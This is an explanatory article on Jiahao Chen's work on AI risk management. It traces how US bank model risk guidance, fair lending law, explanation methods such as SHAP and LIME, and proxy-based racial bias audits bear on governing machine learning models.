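# Jiahao Chen on AI risk management and the lessons of bank model risk practice

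## Bank model rules and Chen's entry into the field, 2011–2019

Jiahao Chen is a machine learning researcher and consultant who works on how organisations should manage the risks of the AI systems they use. Much of that work starts from banking. US banks keep records of their statistical models, have people other than the developers check them, and monitor them after launch. Government supervisors examine how well the banks do this. In papers and public work, Chen examines what other organisations can learn from this practice and where it fails for machine learning models.

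Chen holds a doctorate in chemical physics from the University of Illinois and was a research scientist at MIT until February 2017, according to an online résumé, Peerlist's *Jiahao Chen*. He joined the bank Capital One the next month. In March 2019 he moved to JPMorgan Chase, where he directed AI research and co-wrote papers on weaknesses in how banks govern machine learning. He left for the audit start-up Parity in October 2021. Since September 2022 he has run a consultancy for regulated industries such as finance, employment and healthcare, according to Responsible AI LLC's *About Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC*.

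Model risk management is the process by which a bank identifies, tests, approves and monitors the models it uses. For most of Chen's career, its main text was a document of about twenty pages that two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. New guidance, SR 26-2, superseded it in April 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

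### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component that supplies data and assumptions, a processing component that does the calculation, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form managers can use. The definition is broad enough to include a neural network that estimates the chance of a default, as well as a method whose inputs are entirely expert judgement, if its output is a number.

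Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The two agencies traced it to two causes. A model may contain errors in its theory, data or code. Or a sound model may be used where it doesn't fit, because a bank applies it to a new product or market or doesn't notice that customers have changed their behaviour. The risk grows with the model's complexity, the uncertainty about its inputs, how widely the bank uses it and how much depends on the result. Banks also had to consider their models together, since several can rely on the same data or assumption and fail at the same time. When the OCC (2011) announced the guidance, its senior economist Mark Levonian said that banks should manage model risk like any other risk, by finding its sources, judging its size and taking steps to control it.

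Much of the text is about building models. Developers should begin with a written statement of purpose, explain the mathematics and its limits, compare their approach with alternatives, and show that the data suit the purpose. If they use a stand-in for data they lack, they should identify and justify it. Testing should include extreme input values and market conditions outside the ordinary range, to find where the model stops working. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that developers exercise a good deal of subjective judgement at every stage, and gave this as a reason for having someone else review the work.

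This second review is called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get changes made. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises when the model ships, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the business can ignore their findings. The agencies were sceptical that a model's users could do this job, because users tend not to question a result that favours them.

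Validation is the formal version of this challenge, in which people independent of a model's developers check that the model is sound and suited to its use. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists three elements. Evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the model's design and the evidence for it. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Validation applied to models bought from vendors as well as those a bank built itself. Developers could still do some of the testing if someone with no stake in the result reviewed it critically and did further checks.

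Bankers usually describe the division of labour as "three lines of defence", and the compliance software vendor ValidMind presents this as something SR 11-7 emphasises. The phrase is in fact missing from the nearly identical text that a third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted in 2017. A later copy of that text, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance, and deals with internal audit separately. The fit with the industry's scheme is still close:

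| Line of defence | Who | Duty in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First | The business unit that owns the model | Answers for its development, use and performance, and gives validators what they need |
| Second | Risk-control staff | Manage independent validation, set limits, and can restrict a model's use |
| Third | Internal audit | Tests whether the whole process works, without redoing the validation |

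Both owners and control staff must follow the bank's policies, so compliance is not a separate line here. The board of directors sits above them all and is ultimately responsible for keeping model risk within its tolerance.

### One credit model, from rating to review

Suppose a bank wants a new model to score credit card applications. The steps vary from bank to bank, but Kurshan, Shen and Chen (2020) describe a common sequence in *Towards Self-Regulating AI*. It begins with a risk rating, which reflects how much depends on the model and what kind of model it is. A model that decides who gets credit would probably rate high, which means longer and more thorough reviews.

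The developers then have to document their work. Under SR 11-7, people unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand from the documentation how it works, what it assumes and what its limits are. For example, if the developers trained the card model on existing customers and the bank now plans to offer the card to students, they should note the mismatch in the documentation.

According to Kurshan and colleagues, the validators then judge whether the general approach is reasonable, verify the variables, code and data sources, and analyse the results. The FDIC text gives more detail on their methods. In a sensitivity analysis, the validators change an input slightly and watch the score, because a large jump suggests that the model is unstable. In benchmarking, they compare the scores with those of another model, perhaps one from a vendor. In back-testing, they compare forecasts with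 real outcomes from a period that the developers did not use.

A back-test has to cover the same length of time as the forecast, so testing a credit model that predicts default within two years takes two years of outcomes. Supervisors therefore added "early warning" measures, which begin soon after launch and supplement the full back-test but do not replace it.

If validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the developers fix the problems. It should reject a model whose flaws are too deep to fix. Control staff may grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to deadlines and limits. An approved model goes into the bank's inventory, along with its purpose, its inputs, any restrictions, the names of those responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and the period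 for which the bank expects it to remain valid.

After that, the bank reviews the model at least once a year. Kurshan and colleagues give quarterly, half-yearly and yearly cycles, with the riskiest models reviewed most often. Reviewers also check how often loan officers overrule the score. If officers overrule it often, or if their decisions are consistently better than the model's, the model probably needs rebuilding. The bank validates the model again after any material change.

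### "Bait and switch" at Capital One

Before entering banking, Chen co-founded and led MIT's Julia Lab, which applied the Julia programming language to data science and scientific computing. According to a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, SCAI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), he left academia because companies were making many of the impressive advances in deep learning. At Capital One he worked on machine learning for credit analytics and retail operations. The first models he put into production were a logistic regression and a naive Bayes model, decades-old statistical methods he used to teach, and he felt he had suffered a "bait and switch".

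It is easy to see why such models get through a review. A logistic regression estimates the probability p of an event, such as a default, from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each input has one weight. A validator can read the weight on missed payments, for example, check that its sign makes sense, and calculate exactly how much missed payments changed an applicant's score. Naive Bayes is similarly easy to interpret because it treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and combines them as if they were independent within each class. In a neural network, the inputs pass through layers of interacting weights, and no single weight can be interpreted this way.

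Chen concluded that banking regulations require models whose behaviour humans can understand, and that a bank must prove a model is non-discriminatory before using it. This is Chen's own account, given some years later, and it doesn't say what the two models decided. Responsible AI LLC's *About Jiahao* uses almost the same words, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

The conclusion goes too far as a description of SR 11-7 alone. The guidance does not ban neural networks, but it calls for documentation that an outsider can follow and evidence that the design is sound, which makes an opaque model harder to defend. It does not address discrimination against people. In the FDIC version, the word "discriminatory" occurs only in "discriminatory power", a statistical term for how well a model ranks good risks above bad ones. The demand for fairness came from the fair lending laws, which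 differ from SR 11-7 in legal force.

SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance. The *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, OCC and CFPB, says that guidance lacks the force and effect of law, that the agencies take no enforcement action based on it, and that examiners will not criticise a bank for "violating" it. A bank still could not safely ignore SR 11-7, because examiners could find its risk management unsafe or unsound and cite the guidance as an example of sound practice. Fair lending statutes, by contrast, bind lenders directly.

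### The argument of the 2018 paper

Chen addressed those statutes in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (Chen, 2018), a four-page position paper for a workshop on recommender systems held in Vancouver in October 2018. Chen was the sole author and wrote in a personal capacity, with a disclaimer that the author was not a lawyer and that the views were not necessarily Capital One's. The paper reports no experiments. It argues that credit law requires both fairness and explanation from a lender's models, and that machine learning makes both requirements harder to meet.

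The main law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer credit rights. Chen distinguished two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is, roughly, intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral.

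Disparate impact causes trouble for model builders because a model can produce it even when race is not an input. Postcodes correlate strongly with race, so a model that uses them risks reviving redlining, the refusal of services to minority neighbourhoods. Length of credit history may predict repayment, but it also correlates with age. Even a minimum loan size can disadvantage one group more than another. Machine learning systems that search for predictive patterns will tend to find such correlations, and Chen warned that data from social networks would introduce more of them.

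Chen noted that it was uncertain whether the 1974 Act covers disparate impact at all. The Supreme Court had confirmed the theory for housing law, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, had hinted that it might limit such claims for credit. In April 2026 the bureau finalised a rule that drops disparate impact under the Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on 21 July. Its challengers did not seek an injunction to block it while their case proceeds, and briefing runs into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed another suit in October, which Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Unless a court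 sets the rule aside, this half of Chen's argument now has weaker legal support than it did in 2018.

Card companies generally do not collect applicants' race, yet they may have to show that their decisions do not disadvantage any racial group. Regulators had published a method that uses proxy labels, which are guesses at a person's race from data such as surname and address. Chen cited research suggesting that these guesses exaggerate disparities, and wrote that, as far as he knew, researchers on fair machine learning had not yet discussed how to measure disparate impact when race is not recorded.

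The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit reports, together require lenders to explain why they deny credit. A lender that turns someone down because of information in a credit report must send an adverse action notice. Under the official interpretation of the credit opportunity rules, that notice must give specific reasons, so a lender cannot say only that the model's score was too low. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists three main changes in the 2026 rule, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for particular groups. None of them affects these notices.

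The reporting act also applies to marketing, which is why the paper covers recommender systems. When a lender uses credit bureau data to pick people for a card offer, the offer is firm, meaning the customer only has to accept it. Choosing whom to advertise to is then close to choosing whom to lend to, so a system that recommends cards needs much the same fair lending review as one that approves them.

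Apart from compliance, Chen wanted explanations because they help a lender find mistakes. He cited a Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of Americans have credit report errors that could count against them. Such errors are not spread evenly across racial groups. A lender that can see which input led to a refusal has some chance of noticing that the input was wrong.

Could a complex model give reasons of this kind? Chen thought it might, and pointed to new explanation methods, techniques that produce reasons for a model's output. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case and reads the reasons off the simple model. The paper proposed testing such explanations on people, and offered four hypotheses:

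- Different audiences need different explanations, so experts and the public will agree only moderately about which ones are satisfying.
- Features that someone can measure directly, such as salary, explain more than composite ones, such as a risk band from another model.
- People will prefer explanations from a simple local approximation to those drawn directly from a complex model.
- People's satisfaction may diverge from statistical measures of an explanation's quality.

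Chen had a precedent for the last of these in topic modelling, where software sorts documents by theme. Earlier researchers had found that people rated the topics lower as the statistical fit improved.

For the third and fourth hypotheses, Chen proposed to measure whether people like an explanation, but the legal duty that motivates them requires an adverse action notice to state the reasons for the refusal. A local approximation can be simple and satisfying and still misdescribe what the complex model did, and an applicant who acted on it would be fixing the wrong thing. Logistic regression avoids this problem because the explanation and the model are the same equation.

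## Where bank governance fails for machine learning: the JPMorgan papers, 2020–2021

At JPMorgan, Chen co-wrote several papers on what happens when a bank reviews a model whose weights no validator can interpret. The most detailed is *Towards Self-Regulating AI*, which he presented in October 2020 with Eren Kurshan of Columbia University and Hongda Shen of the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Kurshan and colleagues list 21 challenges and sketch a system to deal with them. Many of the challenges overlap, and most stem from six causes.

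### Why the reviews struggle

The first cause is that banks designed their reviews for older models, such as those that price assets or calculate capital. These models have stated assumptions and readable weights, while a neural network lacks both and has too many parameters to check one by one. Kurshan and colleagues reported that the number of parameters in AI models was growing almost tenfold a year and approaching one trillion.

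Some banks responded by restricting neural networks or forbidding models to keep learning after launch. The paper argues that this does not always reduce risk, since a conservative model can rest on assumptions that don't fit the problem. Its criticism applies mainly to line-by-line review, because back-testing and benchmarking, which SR 11-7 also requires, work on any model that produces a number.

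Reviews are also late and manual. The regulators' requirements cover a model's whole life, but reviewers mostly give feedback after the developers have finished, partly because of backlogs. Risk, legal, compliance, audit and business committees each want a final, locked version, and some have subcommittees that hold their own reviews. If one committee asks for a significant change, the developers make it and the process restarts. The paper says the process often takes close to a year or longer, although banks promise weeks or months in their guidelines. It cites no survey for that figure, which is best read as the authors' own estimate.

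The data keep changing while the model stays locked. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a tested model less reliable. In person-to-person payments, fraudsters can change tactics within days, yet reviewers expect fraud models to assume nearly static patterns. When the pandemic tested this assumption in 2020, most models in financial services had serious accuracy or reliability problems, according to the paper, and firms struggled to retrain them.

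Infrequent monitoring makes drift harder to catch. Many banks monitor their AI models at close to the minimum frequency of once a year. Developers collect the data by hand, write a report and present it to several committees, which can take weeks or months. Banks discover some breaches only when developers retrain the model or a regulator asks about it.

With so many committees, it is hard to say who is accountable for the result. A business team may want a riskier, better-performing model while the risk team wants the opposite, and one committee's advice may contradict another's. Nobody has settled how much evidence developers must provide. Stress tests might help settle this. Banks had standard stress tests for capital models in 2020 but none for most AI models, so developers improvised with a few theoretical scenarios.

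### Illustration: a fraud model that fails on 1 March

In this invented example, a bank reviews its fraud model every 1 January. The model normally stops 80 of the 100 fraudulent payments attempted each day. On 1 March fraudsters adopt a new tactic, and the model now stops only 50. At $500 each, the 30 additional missed frauds cost the bank $15,000 a day.

| Type of check | Days unnoticed | Extra loss |
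|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 306 | $4.59 million |
| Daily check of confirmed fraud, if customers take 30 days to report it and an alert needs three bad days | 33 | $495,000 |
| Daily check of incoming payments, if an alert needs three unusual days | 3 | $45,000 |

The last row is a best case, because it applies only if the new tactic changes something the bank measures. The first row is probably too pessimistic, since angry customers would alert a real bank before the next January. Daily checks also produce false alarms. If each measure gives one on 1% of days, and the bank tracks 20 measures on each of 100 models, staff will receive about 20 a day.

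The yearly review was only a minimum, so a bank could have run daily checks without any change to SR 11-7.

### The proposed system

Kurshan and colleagues wanted to build the checks into the software that runs the model. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Monitoring modules, separate from the model, watch its inputs and outputs. They look for missing data, drift, falling accuracy and unfair results, and write reports automatically. Some use information the model itself may not see, such as age or race, to find inputs that correlate with it.
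2. The bank keeps a library of module templates, for example for bias or data quality. Developers choose the inputs and measures that suit each model. If a rule changes, the bank updates the module everywhere without retraining the models. The modules also run during development, so developers learn about problems earlier.
3. When a measure crosses a threshold, the system alerts a person. The paper expects only partial automation at first.
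4. For some problems there is a prepared response. The system can recalibrate the scores or use a "shadow" model, which runs alongside the main one, for the affected customers.
5. A governance controller collects the modules' outputs and chooses among the responses, with people validating its actions. AI might eventually take over more of this work.
6. The failures that the monitors record become stress tests for the model.

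In the fraud illustration, an input module would alert an analyst after three days. The analyst could then move the suspicious type of payment to a stricter shadow model while developers retrained the main one.

### Problems with the proposal

The paper reports no trial, so its claims of faster reviews and lower costs are predictions. Separating the monitoring from the model is sensible, and more frequent checks would probably shorten failures like the one above. It is less clear who should set the thresholds and who should check the modules.

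There were no universal standards for AI in banking, so the paper has each firm use its own thresholds, based on its appetite for risk. For example, one bank could allow a model's accuracy to differ by two percentage points between groups of customers and another could allow ten, and both banks' systems would report no problem.

Developers would also configure the modules that judge their own models, so they could leave out a measure on which a model does badly. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found that model risk guidelines from five countries call for validators who are independent of development. So the modules can't replace validators, though they could give them better and fresher evidence. Someone independent would also have to review the modules and the controller, which may itself count as a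 model under SR 11-7's broad definition.

The fallback models also raise a legal problem. If a lender finds bias and moves one racial group to a different model, an applicant could call that disparate treatment. Most card lenders would also have only proxy labels for race.

The paper also questions whether manual governance works, on the grounds that US financial institutions paid close to $320 billion in regulatory fines in 2008–2016. But that figure, which comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), covers banks worldwide. BCG's *Global Risk 2017* (2017) says that US regulators imposed most of the penalties, which may explain the error. Toh (2017) reported in *Banks Have Paid $321 Billion in Fines Since the Financial Crisis* that North American banks paid about $204 billion of the total.

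The fines were mostly for things other than failures of model governance. Finch's *World's Biggest Banks Fined $321 Billion Since Financial Crisis* mentions money laundering, market manipulation and terrorist financing. In a separate 2015 Reuters count of 20 banks, $141 billion of $235 billion was for mis-selling US mortgages (IBTimes UK, *20 global banks have paid $235bn in fines*). Much of that conduct came before the 2008 crisis, and so before SR 11-7. The fines don't support the paper's claim, because none of these sources gives a figure for such failures and the paper has no comparison with banks that automated their model governance.

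Kurshan and colleagues were more careful about their own system. They wrote that it "does not aim to provide compliance guarantees", would not fully automate governance and was not a panacea. It would need a large initial investment, and banks would have to simplify their committees to get the full benefit, which is a demanding condition. A bank that kept every committee would still have the old delays and would also have new software to maintain.

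### Why validators should distrust explanations

One of the proposed modules would produce explanations for regulators, customers and auditors. Ten months later, Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, warned against relying too heavily on such explanations. It is a short review of other people's research, written after US regulators asked for public comments on AI in finance. Much of the paper concerns LIME, the local approximation method from Chen's 2018 paper, and its main alternative, SHAP.

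SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between one applicant's score and the average score. Let v(S) be the score we'd expect if we knew only the inputs in the set S. Reveal the inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected score. The importance of input i is the average of this change over every possible order:

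φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

Suppose an applicant's low annual income adds 30 points to their risk score and their missed payments independently add 20. Income is the main reason for the refusal. Now suppose the bank's data also include monthly income. This is annual income divided by twelve, so once we know one figure, the other adds no information.

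| Which income input comes first | Annual income | Monthly income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Monthly | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Average (SHAP importance) | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Missed payments now rank first, although the applicant and the score are the same. A validator who spots the duplicate can add the two halves back together, but inputs that partly overlap, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, are harder to separate. This example uses a version of SHAP that estimates unknown inputs from known ones. Other versions treat the inputs as independent and divide the credit according to how the model uses the two copies, so one copy could get all 30 points and the other none.

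Chen and Storchan also warned that explanation methods often disagree with each other, which matched unpublished findings at JPMorgan. There is no agreed way to tell whether an explanation is correct. The usual measure, fidelity, is how closely a simple approximation follows the real model, but it gives too much weight to combinations of inputs that never occur. A dishonest developer can exploit those combinations by making a biased model produce unbiased results for them, a trick known as "fairwashing". They added that people tend to over-trust these explanations whatever their expertise, so a validator's training offers little protection.

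They also warned that detailed explanations can expose a confidential model. Their real-world example was Chase's "5/24" rule, a limit on new cards that the public worked out by comparing applicants' results. No explanation method was involved, so the example is weak evidence that explanations expose models.

Chen and Storchan concluded that firms should choose an explanation method for a particular purpose and audience. A validator therefore cannot establish that a model is sound from a SHAP chart alone.

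### Later research on explanation methods

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly strengthened the warning. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and applicant. For one refused loan, the top three reasons in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The results differ because the software estimates SHAP values from a sample, here of 100 background cases. Such changes occurred even for high-confidence predictions. One sampling method made the explanations more consistent, but they could then differ from those based on the full data.

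Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that part of the problem has no technical fix. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can include every input, be faithful to the model and remain stable when the bank retrains it. They checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income is the top reason in about half of the retrained models and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They propose averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. But a lender has to give the reasons for one particular model's decision, and the average may not describe that model.

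Some evidence is reassuring. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The credit limit ranked first among the inputs in 96 of them, and the rankings agreed closely overall. The middle of the list was much less stable, with one input taking 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. However, these rankings were averaged over all customers, and a refused applicant needs the reasons for their own case.

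SHAP and LIME still disagree. In a credit risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, was eleventh under SHAP. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left both methods out of its main analysis because they were too unstable. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies a flaw in the usual definition of v(S) that can make SHAP scores misleading, and describes corrected scores.

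These methods are still useful for finding mistakes, such as a model that relies heavily on an input it should not use. A validator who uses them should at least repeat the runs, group correlated inputs and try a second method. If the main reason changes from run to run, the lender has no good basis for citing it in an adverse action notice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that explanations can be inaccurate and unstable, but think regulators may still want to allow complex models that perform better if banks add adequate safeguards.

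### When the definitions change

Explanations also depend on what the inputs mean. After a merger, for example, one bank's database might count each person as a customer while the other's counts each household. A model that uses "products per customer" would keep producing scores, but the input would no longer mean the same thing.

In *Ontology drift is a challenge for explainable data governance*, Chen (2021) discussed this problem in connection with BCBS 239, a 2013 standard from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The standard has 11 principles for how banks combine and report data about their risks. Under it, banks should have a common set of data definitions, or reliable automated ways to reconcile several sets. Chen argued that old firms have built up "metadata debt", meaning that they never consistently recorded what their data represent. Fixing this is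 expensive because experts have to label the data, and reorganisations may drive those experts away.

Adopting an industry standard doesn't keep definitions fixed, because the standards change too. Chen counted the concepts in one of them, the Financial Industry Business Ontology, from 2017 to early 2021. The total fell from 3,921 to 2,960, and quarterly additions and removals ranged from 2.2% to 34% of the list. These counts miss concepts that kept their names but changed their meanings, and they don't show that any model failed because of the changes. Still, they are a good reason to record which version of a definition each model uses.

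The paper's statistical argument is wrong. Chen claimed that banks had made the least progress on the BCBS 239 principles most closely related to explanation, and that some scores had fallen. In his own table, all 11 scores rose. The principle on clear and useful reports, which he rated highly relevant to explanation, rose the most, from 3.000 to 3.455 on a four-point scale. That change is five times its standard error of 0.091, so its p-value should be far below 0.001, but the table gives 0.326, which would mean the change was not statistically significant. The printed p-values match what you get without dividing each change by its standard error.

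### Beyond the model

Even a well-documented model with stable explanations can cause harm if nobody has the power or the incentive to stop it. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021) is about this problem and describes ten practical obstacles to ethical AI. Like "Seven challenges", it is a review without new experiments, written for the same August 2021 workshop.

Several of the obstacles concern who is in charge. According to the paper, a small group, mostly business executives, makes the design decisions in most companies. Ethics committees have little power, and some technology companies had overruled or dismantled theirs. Many AI rules rely on self-regulation, which creates conflicts of interest.

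This last point is in tension with the 2020 paper, which Chen and Kurshan also co-wrote. They used "self-regulation" to mean automatic controls inside a bank's systems, and the bank would still have supervisors. But the bank would choose its own thresholds, so the later warning applies to the earlier proposal.

Other obstacles concern evidence. Companies buy data from brokers who collect it from social media, public records and purchases, often with poor quality control. Outside credit and a few other areas, people have little right to see or correct this data. Independent auditors may be unable to get the data or pay for the computing they need, a problem the paper calls "too big to audit". Small groups that fall outside the usual legal categories may suffer discrimination that no one thinks to measure. Employees are often the first to see a problem, but the paper notes that whistleblowers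 are protected only in limited circumstances, such as in finance.

Banks have some protections that other users of AI lack, including credit reporting law and supervisors who can demand to see a model. A technology company could copy a bank's documentation and monitoring and still have no one outside the company with the authority to make it act on the findings.

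## Taking the bank lessons to NIST, 2021–2022

In September 2021 Parity, an audit start-up that Chen was about to join, sent two letters to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST was writing guidance on AI for organisations of every kind, and Parity urged it to learn from the banks. *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270* (O'Sullivan, 2021) commented on a draft about bias in AI. *Response to AI Risk Management Framework RFI (NIST-2021-0004)* (O'Sullivan, 2021) followed five days later and discussed a planned AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

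### Who was speaking

Parity's chief executive, Liz O'Sullivan, sent both letters, which are signed "The Parity Team". Neither names Chen as an author, and his résumé on Peerlist lists him at JPMorgan until October. But the bias letter cites eight papers that he wrote or co-wrote, and the second letter cites three of them. He may have helped draft the letters, but nothing shows that he did, so the opinions below are Parity's.

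Parity was also selling governance software, and in the second letter it recommends the product by name and promises that the software will support whatever framework NIST adopts. For many of its claims about how companies behave, Parity cites "our experience" and gives no figures.

### What Parity asked for

Parity was surprised that NIST's draft on bias covered all of financial services in two citations. It argued that banks were an "instructive reference" because they had the oldest rules of this kind. It also said NIST's diagram of the process was too simple because it left out the repeated rounds of review under the three lines of defence. O'Sullivan said these reviews added "many months, if not years", citing the 2020 paper by Kurshan, Shen and Chen, whose own figure was only an estimate.

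Parity wanted firms to document both their models and their data in language that lawyers, managers and customers could follow, rather than rely on LIME and SHAP charts alone.

Parity also wanted NIST to give testing its own section. Developers commonly train a model on a random 80% of their data and test it on the other 20%. If the card model's data come only from existing customers, so does the test set, and the model can pass without anyone learning how it treats students. Small groups are also hard to assess, because a group that makes up 1% of a 2,000-person test set has only 20 members, and a single error changes its error rate by five percentage points. Parity therefore favoured test sets that deliberately include more unusual cases and more people from small groups. It also objected to broad labels such as "Asian", which can hide large differences between, say, Chinese and Southeast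 Asian customers.

According to O'Sullivan, the popular software toolkits for removing bias often fail in practice. Some fixes work on the training data but not on new people, and some tools handle only yes-or-no decisions. Parity wanted firms to test a fix as carefully as the original model.

Finally, Parity warned against using one standard workflow for every use of AI, because some systems have the wrong goal to begin with. Its example was exam software that infers cheating from eye movements, which disadvantages people with visual disabilities no matter how well the developers document it.

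This emphasis on context seems to conflict with the advice to copy banks, whose rules were written for credit models. The two are compatible if other organizations copy only the banks' procedures. A hospital can keep records, have independent people test its models and monitor them after launch, but it will need different tests and limits.

### Measuring bias without knowing race

The letters are most technical on how to check a lender for racial bias when it doesn't record applicants' race, a problem Chen had already studied. O'Sullivan told NIST that the law forbids card and car lenders to record race. This is slightly too strong, because lenders may ask applicants to volunteer the information for compliance checks, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

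The usual measure of disparity is the difference between two approval rates:

δ = P(approved | group a) − P(approved | group b)

Here a is the advantaged group, so a positive δ means that the lender approves the disadvantaged group less often. The best-known way to produce proxy labels, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race)

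The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. Regulators used BISG in a case that ended with a $98 million fine for a car lender. Nobody had explained why BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities.

Chen and colleagues looked for the explanation in mortgage data, because mortgage lenders do record race. They took about 17 million US applications from 2011–2012, hid the race column, and guessed each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract. Their method was cruder than BISG because the public data have no surnames. They then calculated the disparity in two ways and compared the results with the true disparity.

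The first way assigns an applicant to a group if the probability that they belong to it exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and excludes anyone who doesn't pass the threshold for any group. This method overestimated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because it mostly counted Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in tracts where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overestimate worse and increased the share of applicants excluded from 6.5% to 63%.

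The second way keeps the probabilities, so an applicant with a 70% chance of being white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant. This method underestimated the gap because in most places white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and giving all neighbours the same probabilities hides some of that difference. Chen and colleagues preferred it anyway because its error has only one source and is easier to reason about. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants the pattern was different, and the threshold method could err in either direction.

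### Illustration: an audit that gets the direction wrong

In this invented example, a lender has 200 applicants in two areas.

| Area | Group a | Group b | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 applicants, 50% approved | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 41 of 100 |
| 2 | 30 applicants, 80% approved | 70 applicants, 40% approved | 52 of 100 |

The lender favours group a in both areas. Overall it approves 59% of group a and 34% of group b, so the true gap is +25 points.

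An auditor who knows only people's addresses labels everyone in area 1 as a and everyone in area 2 as b. The measured gap is 41% − 52%, or −11 points, so the lender appears to favour group b. The sign is reversed because most of group b lives in area 2, which has the higher approval rate. Weighting by probability gives −4 points, which is closer but still has the wrong sign.

An auditor can't tell from the addresses alone which group the lender favours. Area 1 had 41 approvals and only 30 applicants from group b, so between 11 and 41 of those approvals went to group a. In area 2, group a received between 0 and 30. Group a therefore received between 11 and 71 of the 93 approvals, and the gap lies somewhere between −71 and +49 points.

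Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, proxy data are consistent with a range of disparities, so any single figure is spurious. They also showed how to calculate the range, which is narrower when the proxies are more informative. If the whole range lies above zero, the auditor has good evidence of a disparity.

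In both letters, Parity cited this work and asked NIST to include estimates of uncertainty in any measurement of bias. This is probably the letters' best-supported request, but Parity overstated the case for it. It told NIST that proxy errors are so large that they can reverse the sign of a measured bias, citing the mortgage study and a 2016 paper by Yan Zhang. The example shows that reversal is mathematically possible, but the mortgage study describes overestimates and underestimates, not reversals, and Kallus and colleagues summarise Zhang's result as an overestimate.

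More recent research supports the general worry. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabelled 15.1% of people in Florida voter data and often classifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that neither the threshold method nor the weighted one reliably approaches the true disparity as the sample grows. It cites a study of small-business loans in which the estimated approval gap was 1.4 points using weighted BISG and 2.3 using probabilities based on applicants' images. The images are also a proxy, so the second figure isn't necessarily correct.

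*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines audits that include proxy race in a regression with other variables. Each group's coefficient mixes the effects for everyone given that label, rightly or wrongly. This can distort the result even if most of the labels are correct, so better labels may not be enough either.

### Reject inference

Lenders also lack data on the people they refuse. A bank's accounts show when a borrower defaults, but not when the bank refused someone who would have repaid. Estimating how refused applicants would have behaved is called reject inference, and O'Sullivan described it to NIST as a second major obstacle to measuring fairness.

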